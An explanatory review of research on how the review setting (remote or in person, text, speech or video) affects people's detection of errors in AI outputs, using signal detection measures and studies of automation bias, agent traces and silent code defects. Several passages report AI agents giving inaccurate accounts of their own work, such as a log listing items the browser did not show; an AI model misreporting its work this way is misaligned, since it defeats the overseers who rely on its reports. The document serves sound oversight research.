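# Remote and In-Person Review of AI Outputs: How the Setting Affects Error Detection

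## What a review setting consists of, and how error detection is measured

Many organisations that use AI for consequential work have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist reads an AI-written finding before it enters the patient's file, and a programmer reads AI-written code before it goes into a product. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Error detection is one part of oversight, and it requires someone to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

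People review AI outputs in very different settings. Some read text alone on a screen, some talk to a colleague by video, and some stand next to the machine they are supervising. The setting might change how many errors they catch, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take.

Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI system to write a weekly stock report from delivery notes and scanner records, and one week the report lists 400 pallets of paint instead of the 40 on the delivery note. The company could send the report to a contractor in another city, who sees only the text and sends back a list of doubtful passages. Or it could give the report to two employees who share a desk in the warehouse office, with the delivery notes in front of them and the paint in the next room.

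Suppose the two employees find the error and the contractor misses it. This comparison of in-person and remote review changes four things at once, and any of them could explain the result. First, the employees are close to the AI system's surroundings, so they can walk next door and count pallets. Second, they are close to each other. Third, they see the output as text with its source documents, while the contractor sees only the text. (In other workplaces, the output might be speech, live video, or a result with an action trace, the record of the steps an AI agent took to reach it.) Fourth, the employees can ask and answer questions live, while the contractor has to write and wait.

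These four parts make up the review setting, and one can easily change without the others. A contractor on a video call is far from the employees but can question them live. Two people in one office may read without speaking to each other. In the paint example, the delivery note alone might explain the whole difference, because the contractor could have found the error from another city if the company had attached a scan of the note. The number of reviewers also matters. If each of two employees has a 70% chance of spotting an error, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will spot it 91% of the time, even if they never speak.

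Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively: the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and fitting intentions. The setting most obviously affects knowledge, but it can affect the others too. A reviewer beside a robot may be able to reach its stop button, and a reviewer alone with a dull screen may struggle to keep paying attention.

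### What each medium lets reviewers do

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) provides the standard vocabulary for comparing ways of communicating. It uses "grounding" to mean the work people do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose, and it lists eight properties that a medium may or may not have.

| Property | Meaning | Example from review work |
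|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Two people share the same physical surroundings | One reviewer sees which delivery note the other has picked up |
| Visibility | They can see each other | On a video call, a reviewer sees a colleague frown at a figure |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | On the telephone, a reviewer hears the warehouse manager hesitate before confirming a number |
| Cotemporality | One person receives a message at about the time the other produces it | A colleague hears a question as the reviewer asks it |
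| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | A colleague shakes their head while the reviewer is still reading a passage aloud |
| Sequentiality | Their turns cannot get out of order | In a call, the answer follows its question; by email, it may arrive after three messages about other pages |
| Reviewability | Messages remain available for rereading | A reviewer compares a total on page 2 with a table on page 11 |
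| Revisability | The sender can change a message privately before sending it | A reviewer checks again and deletes a mistaken objection |

Face-to-face conversation has only the first six properties, and email has only the last two. Text-only review therefore has an advantage over conversation, because reviewers can reread a written message, and checking often means going back over the same passage. Reviewers who discuss a printed report in person get both sets of benefits.

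Clark and Brennan argue that when a medium lacks a property, people have to use other techniques, and the effort involved changes. Pointing takes almost no effort for two people at a desk but is impossible on the telephone. Starting an exchange takes a word face to face, whereas by email the sender has to find the right address, write the message and hope that someone reads it soon. Clark and Brennan's general principle is that people try to minimize their combined effort. In the warehouse, this suggests that an employee with a small doubt will point to the line and say "this one?", while the contractor, who would have to describe the passage and wait a day for an answer, may not mention a similar doubt.

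That last step is an inference, though. The theory concerns how two people come to understand each other and how much effort that takes, and it makes no predictions about error detection. Some experimental work supports the part about visual information. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) reports that pairs doing a physical task communicate more easily and perform better when they can see a common workspace. But doing a physical task together is quite different from finding a wrong number in a report.

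The list also needs slight adjustment for AI review. Copresence in Clark and Brennan's sense is between two people, but a reviewer can be co-present with a person, a machine, or both. A finished AI report is reviewable but cannot answer questions, and a chatbot that can answer them may make the same errors as the report.

### Telling better detection from readier flagging

Suppose a company changes its review setting and the hit rate, the share of faulty outputs that reviewers flag, rises from 70% to 80%. The reviewers may have become better at telling faulty outputs from correct ones, or they may just be flagging more of everything. To tell which, one also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly flag.

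Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates. Each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty outputs give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap, since a correct report may contain an odd-looking figure and a faulty one may read smoothly. The reviewer flags an output when the evidence passes some threshold. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, observers can move this threshold to suit the payoffs. For example, a reviewer will probably lower it if their manager complains about every missed error, and raise it if the manager complains about wasted time.

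Two numbers then describe a reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from faulty outputs and the average evidence from correct ones, measured in units of their spread. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

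d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from correct ones. The reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs if c is positive and flags them readily if c is negative.

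Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this framework suits human oversight because oversight depends on reliable error detection, and because features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity, readiness to report errors, or both. They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. For unfair outputs, the analyst must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs count as errors. Any use of d′ likewise requires someone to know independently which outputs are faulty.

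Here is how the arithmetic works for two imaginary reviewers who each check 200 outputs, of which 20 are faulty and 180 are correct.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 18 of 180 | 45 of 180 |
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.524 | 0.842 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
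| d′ | 1.81 | 1.52 |
| c | 0.38 | −0.08 |

Reviewer B catches two more errors than A but is worse at telling faulty outputs from correct ones. B catches more because of a lower threshold for flagging, which also produces 27 more false alarms. If A lowered their threshold enough to catch 16 of the 20 faulty outputs as well, the model predicts that A would wrongly flag about 30 correct ones, against B's 45. A company that wants more errors caught would therefore do better to ask A to flag more freely than to replace A with B. At the reviewers' current thresholds, B may still be the safer choice where a missed error is very expensive and a false alarm wastes only a minute.

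Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here. Reviewer A judges 88% of the outputs correctly and reviewer B 75.5%, but a reviewer who flagged nothing would score 90%, because 180 of the 200 outputs contain no errors. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance but can still hide a difference in criterion. Dong and colleagues describe two language models with almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

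These formulas assume that the evidence from faulty and correct outputs is equally spread out, which may not be true. They also fail when a reviewer flags all of the faulty outputs or none of the correct ones, because z of 1 or 0 is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a log-linear correction for this. The usual version adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs, so 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21. Small samples also make d′ imprecise. With only 20 faulty outputs, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.3, so for real reviewers a gap of 0.29 would be weak evidence of any difference.

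The measures d′ and c are useful for comparing review settings mainly because a change in setting could affect either one. Source files on the desk give the reviewer evidence, which should raise d′. A colleague who built the AI system and sits a metre away might supply no evidence and only make the reviewer reluctant to object, which would raise c. It isn't always obvious in advance which effect to expect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other AI systems' recommendations, sets out two rival predictions about long and elaborate action traces. They might make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′, or they might make the overseer more doubtful and lead it to reject more correct work, which would lower c.

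Neither number includes review time, which has to be measured separately. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), on court cases in which the defendant has not responded, reports that an AI assistant raised reviewers' average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%. Without the time figures, a reader could not tell whether accuracy rose because reviewers spent longer checking. More checking can improve error detection, as a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates. In that test, a single language model checked financial briefs with seeded errors and could look up lines in the original company statements. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may not follow the same curve, but if reviewers in one setting spend twice as long as those in another, a difference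 in hit rate is weak evidence of the setting's own effect.

When the settings involve different numbers of people, one setting can take less working time but more elapsed time than another. Two employees who spend half an hour together use an hour of working time, while a contractor's emailed question may take two minutes to write and a day to get an answer.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also show automation bias, a failure specific to checking machines in which they rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it against other information. Sterz and colleagues quote the classic description of the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

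Researchers distinguish omission errors from commission errors. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not report it. For example, if a warehouse report leaves out a leak in the roof, employees who treat the report as complete may overlook the puddle. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice. An employee makes one by approving the system's count of 400 pallets when the delivery note open on the desk lists 40.

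The contractor who approves the same figure had no delivery note to consult, so their mistake may have nothing to do with automation bias. Keeping the two cases separate is useful because the contractor needs the document, which the employee already has.

When the task is to flag faulty outputs, omission and commission errors both count as misses. But a commission error can also produce a false alarm if the automated system is itself a checker. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, teachers judge an essay that comes with a software estimate of how much of it AI wrote, either 7% or 87%. A teacher who rejects an honest essay because of a wrong 87% estimate makes a commission error by following bad advice, and also raises a false alarm.

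Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, show how strongly a system's output can influence the people reviewing it. They asked 48 physicians (including 18 final-year medical students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The participants learned beforehand that the system had scored 96% in validation. Its recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly across the blocks, but their final answers got worse, so some of them must have given up a correct judgment for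 a wrong recommendation.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of the participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, automation bias and the physicians coming to doubt themselves faster than they doubted the AI. Confidence was not much of a safeguard in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) either, where lone reviewers of an AI programming agent were often highly confident while they missed silent defects, which are errors in outputs that look complete.

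### What direct evidence exists

All of the physicians worked at a laptop with headphones and had no further contact with the experimenter. Schlicker and colleagues point out that the physicians had no patient in front of them and little other clinical information. The experiment could not test whether having a colleague or the patient in the room would have helped them notice that the system was failing, because every participant had the same setting.

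Searches of arXiv and the open web in autumn 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned people to check the same AI outputs either remotely or in person. The searches did not cover medical databases such as PubMed, so they may well have missed a clinical trial of this kind.

Existing studies vary something other than whether review is remote or in person. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) is probably the closest in method. Its two online experiments use signal detection theory to study people checking information extracted by an AI system. Both the information participants received beforehand and the way the task presented its information significantly changed how well they detected errors. This is good evidence that the form of the output matters, but the experiments did not vary the other parts of the setting. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou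 and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and varied whether the label attributed the score to a person or to an AI system. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had groups and individuals use AI advice to judge the risk that defendants would reoffend, and compared the two. Their study bears on whether working with others helps, but not on whether they have to be in the same room.

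Much of the remaining work recruits participants through online platforms. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) drew on 577 American adults from one such platform, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) drew on 240, whose tasks included looking for grammatical errors. Online recruitment is cheap and provides large samples, but it makes it hard to seat participants next to a colleague or a machine.

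Researchers could run the missing experiment by taking one set of outputs with known faults, randomly assigning reviewers to work alone, with a colleague on a video call or with a colleague at the same desk, and giving half of each group the source files. To detect a gap in d′ as large as the one between Reviewers A and B, they would need only about 400 judgments of faulty outputs in each of the groups they compare, or 20 reviewers with 20 faulty outputs each. They would need more judgments the more reviewers differ from one another. Until someone runs this experiment, the best evidence comes from related studies that varied one part of the setting at a time, with people who inspect code, work alongside robots or supervise self-driving vehicles.

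## One reviewer checking an AI agent on a screen

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching websites or editing files, and then returns a result. The reviewer often works alone, from a screen that shows the result and some record of the steps. The contractor in the warehouse example works in a similar way, so this setting is a useful baseline for remote text-only review.

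Experiments on this kind of review show how many errors lone reviewers miss and, more usefully, why. Sometimes the reviewer lacks the information that would expose an error, as the contractor did. At other times the information is on the screen or a click away, but the reviewer does not look for it or misreads it. In those cases, supplying more documents may not help much.

### Different displays of the same agent's work

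*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI displays a long action trace, with the agent's plan, a written description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

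In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked, but many results were still wrong. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer.

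In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, although the browser showed only two. In the aquarium task, the agent usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the ticket price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A third participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided "I'm just gonna trust it".

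Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three summaries of it. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to the supporting screenshots, and the third was a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers and could still open the full trace. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

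| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Checklist and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

Reviewers using the checklist did best on both wrong and correct answers, so they were not simply more inclined to flag answers as wrong. However, each display was tested with a different set of three tasks, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Checklist users also spent over two minutes longer on each answer.

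Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable procedure, such as reading every delivery note and adding up the totals, and still misread 40 as 400. A flowchart makes the procedure easy to approve and hides the misread figure. Participants also struggled with the checklist, which left the steps out. Those using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the linked text.

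For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore combined the two, placing the checklist and assumptions under the full trace and linking each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

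| Measure | Original | Redesigned | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

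With so few participants, the intervals are wide and only the last one excludes zero (barely), so the speed gain is tentative. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each display. The small gain in accuracy comes entirely from the correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the original display and none with the redesigned one. The redesign also seems to have made participants more confident when they missed an error.

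The checklist's green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met received a tick. The redesigned display organized the agent's information better but added no independent evidence.

Participants could check the agent's work independently because they could use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves. This may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life. Ten of the twelve took part in person, with a researcher there to remind them of the time, so a lone reviewer working from home might catch fewer than 13 of 24.

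### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* followed reviewers' checks in more detail, using errors the researchers had planted. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it visibly failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

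One task was to calculate each member's total charges, minus any refunds, at a gym-like business. The defective code ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants easily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

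The researchers traced what each participant did before handing over the code. Their counts show where the 43 unsuccessful reviews went wrong.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
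| Recognized the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of these cases, participants never saw a result that exposed the defect, although they all had the complete code, the requirements and a place to run tests. They did not know which test to run because they had no guess about what might be wrong. Better access to the agent would not have given them one, though a colleague who asked "what about refunds?" might have. In another five cases, participants saw the right test result but did not realize what it meant.

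Programming knowledge seems to help with both problems. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The results suggest that a company would struggle to tell from remote reviewers' behaviour whether they are checking properly. Smart glasses recorded participants' eye movements, and a watch recorded heart and breathing measures. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Across all participants, the eyes moved less often when people resolved a defect, but this pattern largely disappeared among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other. Their rate of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) went in the opposite direction.

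Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They weren't typing for 62% of the time when they resolved the defect and 43% when they missed it, a large difference of 1.29 standard deviations. They may have spent that time reading and thinking. But someone who finds a defect also needs time to fix it, so the extra minutes may partly be a result of success rather than a cause.

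Visible failures may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could easily be smaller in a larger study. Participants also resolved more silent defects in the second half of the experiment (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36), after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

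### Errors with the evidence already on the screen

Two larger experiments gave reviewers everything they needed. The first, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions. The workers believed that an AI system had extracted the figures from company reports, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. Each screen showed the original table, the suggested figure and the rules for deciding which figures counted.

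Workers caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In another case, the suggested figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly. For errors like these, people needed to understand the source document as well as have it.

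Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages people from reporting errors. Half of the workers could simply mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right value. Those who had to type the value flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

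This looks like a change in the response criterion, with little sign that workers became worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop*, as published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, presents the change as a problem because workers accepted more wrong suggestions. Where false alarms do more harm than missed errors, the typing requirement might be an improvement. Beck and colleagues suggest that organizations could have one group flag errors and another correct them.

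The finding also gives some experimental support to the earlier inference from Clark and Brennan that reviewers are less likely to report small doubts when reporting them takes effort. Having to type one number reduced flagging, even though it is much less work than describing a doubtful passage in writing. The experiment does not show how much further a written explanation would reduce it.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong did not matter either. Attitudes did seem to matter. Of the 2,784 workers, 1,230 had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. Attitudes could not be assigned at random, so something else about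 sceptical people may explain the difference.

Teachers had even less to find in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, because each of the five answers in a student's exercise was already marked as correct or incorrect. The 1,339 Greek teachers also saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was too harsh if four answers were correct (a fair grade of 8) and too generous if only one was (a fair grade of 2). The suggestion was randomly labeled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

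When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades that were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. These raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the gap by 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

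The teachers had nothing left to look up, so the label must have affected how they weighed the information they already had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account of the research from one author's university, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to correct a harsh AI grade. It is less clear why the label had an effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' views of the AI system's ability and responsibility. But on average the teachers rated the AI system less favourably than the human colleague, and they gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their decision.

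### Asking questions in writing

A reviewer with a doubt can also ask about it. Whether the answer helps depends a lot on who or what gives it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants could question the agent in writing at any time. Some asked it to "check" its code without saying what to look for, which the researchers counted as a generic check. Another participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. Such tests can work, but only if the person knows what they cover and can interpret the results. The study cannot measure the benefit of asking questions, because everyone was free to ask them. The controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cannot measure it either, because it removed the chat function from both displays. Three of its participants said they wanted to question the agent directly.

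Earlier studies tested more elaborate written exchanges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they could not read. Some judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story and might be arguing for the wrong answer. Others watched two advisers argue for opposite answers and could question both. Judges were right 74% of the time with one adviser and 84% with two. Both groups could ask questions, so the gain came from hearing an opposing case. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

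These judges had very little information, and an opponent had a reason to bring up facts that the first adviser left out. Later results are less encouraging for reviewers who can look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, told people that an AI system was right most of the time but not always, and tested several simple ways of helping them check it. None helped overall, although showing arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. In a second study, people who did their own research online used what they found to confirm what they already believed, and became more confident in the system's answers even when those answers were wrong.

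The contractor with the stock report may therefore gain little from chatting with the AI system that wrote it, since the system may repeat its own mistake. Asking the warehouse manager is more promising because the manager can go and look at the paint. Reviewers in these experiments had no one like that to ask.

### How developers review agents at work

Participants in laboratory experiments usually review a finished output that they do not need for anything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents in their jobs, 12 of them from the same large technology company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. They cannot show how many errors the developers missed, but they show how the developers' work differs from the experiments.

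The developers put in much of their effort before the agent had produced any output to review. They listed actions it must never take, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small pieces. One developer explained that a small piece leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong. Most developers rarely watched the agent work and instead noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

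When reviewing an agent's output, developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate description of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to how much agents produce, and probably no one could read all of it.

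However, the laboratory results suggest when these shortcuts fail. People who judged an answer by the agent's steps accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. Silent defects pass the available tests, so a developer who relies only on those tests will miss them. The least experienced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also resolved the fewest defects. One interviewed developer reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it.

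People checked much more carefully when the stakes were high. One developer approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would make decisions based on the developer's understanding of it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. *Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular AI users before its experiment, and they described similar habits. Laboratory error rates could therefore be too high for important work on familiar code. They could be too low for routine work, because people in an experiment may expect a trick. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted to checking more thoroughly in the second half after suspecting "a trap in the questions".

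Real review also involves repeated checking, which the experiments mostly leave out. When a developer asks the agent to fix one problem, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to check everything again. Developers also found the agent's code slower to review than their own because they did not know why it was written that way. Most of them could limit this extra work by giving the agent small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not study longer and more complex tasks, where a developer who only glances at the result is more likely to miss something.

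## The same content as text, speech or video

The reviewers described so far read an AI system's output on a screen, but they could also have listened to it. A warehouse employee with both hands full might ask a voice assistant how much paint is in stock and be told, incorrectly, "four hundred pallets". Whether the employee catches the mistake may depend on the format of the answer, even if the wording is the same.

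Two groups of experiments favored different forms because they tested different kinds of error. In one, voice assistants made false statements in their ordinary voice, and people believed the false information more readily when they heard it than when they read it. In the other, fabricated political speeches had faults in the voice and the picture, and people recognized them far more often from audio or video than from a transcript.

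### Hearing and reading the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on speech comes from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,222 people judged short answers to general-knowledge questions. Some read the answers as online encyclopedia entries, some watched recordings of a chatbot typing them out, and the rest heard a voice assistant speak them. The wording was the same in all three forms.

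Half of the answers each person received were correct, and the other half contained false facts or contradicted themselves. One answer correctly advised people to make loud noises if they met a wolf, but said this would help them go unnoticed. In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes another answer that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms.

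Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. In both experiments, the gap between their ratings of correct and faulty answers was smaller for speech than for the encyclopedia entries. The effect was not large. In the first experiment it explained 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, and in the second it explained 2%.

Gaiser and Utz (2024) found much the same in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, with 399 and 398 participants in Germany. Each person either read six answers as a search engine's text or heard them in a smart speaker's voice, and rated their credibility from 1 to 7.

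| | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of faulty answers, first experiment | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Average rating of faulty answers, second experiment | 5.24 | 5.56 |
| How far errors lowered the rating, first experiment | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| How far errors lowered the rating, second experiment | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The last two rows come from statistical models of the ratings, in which correct answers received about the same rating in both forms. Listeners therefore seem to have been worse at telling faulty answers from correct ones, which would be a lower d′ in signal detection terms, and not simply more inclined to believe everything.

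But readers also rated faulty answers highly, at an average of more than 5 out of 7, although some of those answers recommended feeding a wolf. Ratings of faulty answers differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation between hearing and reading.

Utz writes in a summary that people recognized contradictions and misinformation less often in speech. That goes slightly further than the experiments, in which participants gave ratings and were not asked to flag errors. A person may notice a contradiction and still give a generous rating, so the ratings cannot be converted into error detection rates. Participants also could not question the assistant, and Anderl and colleagues excluded 44 people from their first experiment for looking facts up online. The experiments therefore show what people notice unaided, whereas reviewers are supposed to look things up. The difference between speech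 and text could be smaller or larger when people check against a source.

Gaiser and Utz also varied whether an answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. Listeners rated answers with no source as highly as those with a reputable source in both experiments. Readers rated answers with no source lower in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether text makes people more alert to a missing source. The finding about listeners matters for review because a reviewer who does not notice that a source is missing is unlikely to ask for one.

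Errors made less difference to people who felt involved in the subject, although Gaiser and Utz had expected them to make more. One explanation they offer is that these people skimmed the answers because they thought they already knew them. An experienced warehouse employee could skim a familiar weekly report for the same reason.

### Why errors may be easier to miss in speech

Utz gives two explanations. The first is that speech lacks what Clark and Brennan call reviewability, so listeners cannot go back over it as readers can with text. To notice the contradiction about appendicitis, a listener has to remember one sentence while hearing the next. The second is that a humanlike voice makes people feel they are talking to an intelligent being, so they assume, as they would in conversation, that what they hear is true.

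The typing chatbot helps separate the effect of rereading from that of conversational style, because its answers are conversational text that people can reread. If only rereading matters, people should judge these answers as well as they judge an encyclopedia entry, but if only the style matters, they should do as badly as with the voice assistant.

The two experiments by Anderl and colleagues had different results. In the first, people distinguished correct from faulty answers better with the chatbot than with the voice assistant, and the chatbot did not differ significantly from the encyclopedia. In the second, people did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia, and the chatbot did not differ significantly from the voice assistant. Anderl and colleagues conclude that both explanations are partly right, with the chatbot falling between the voice assistant and the encyclopedia.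 That is plausible, but both effects were small and each appeared in only one experiment, so they could also be partly due to chance.

Their other measures are slight evidence against a simple version of the first explanation. Participants found speech harder to follow than text, but people usually believe information less when it is hard to follow, so this cannot explain why they believed the voice assistant more. Listeners also reported putting in as much mental effort as readers. Participants felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when they heard the voice assistant (3.4 out of 7 in the first experiment) or watched the chatbot type (3.7) than when they read the encyclopedia (2.5). Those who felt this more strongly tended to find the information more credible, but the researchers did not vary the feeling itself, so something else may explain the link.

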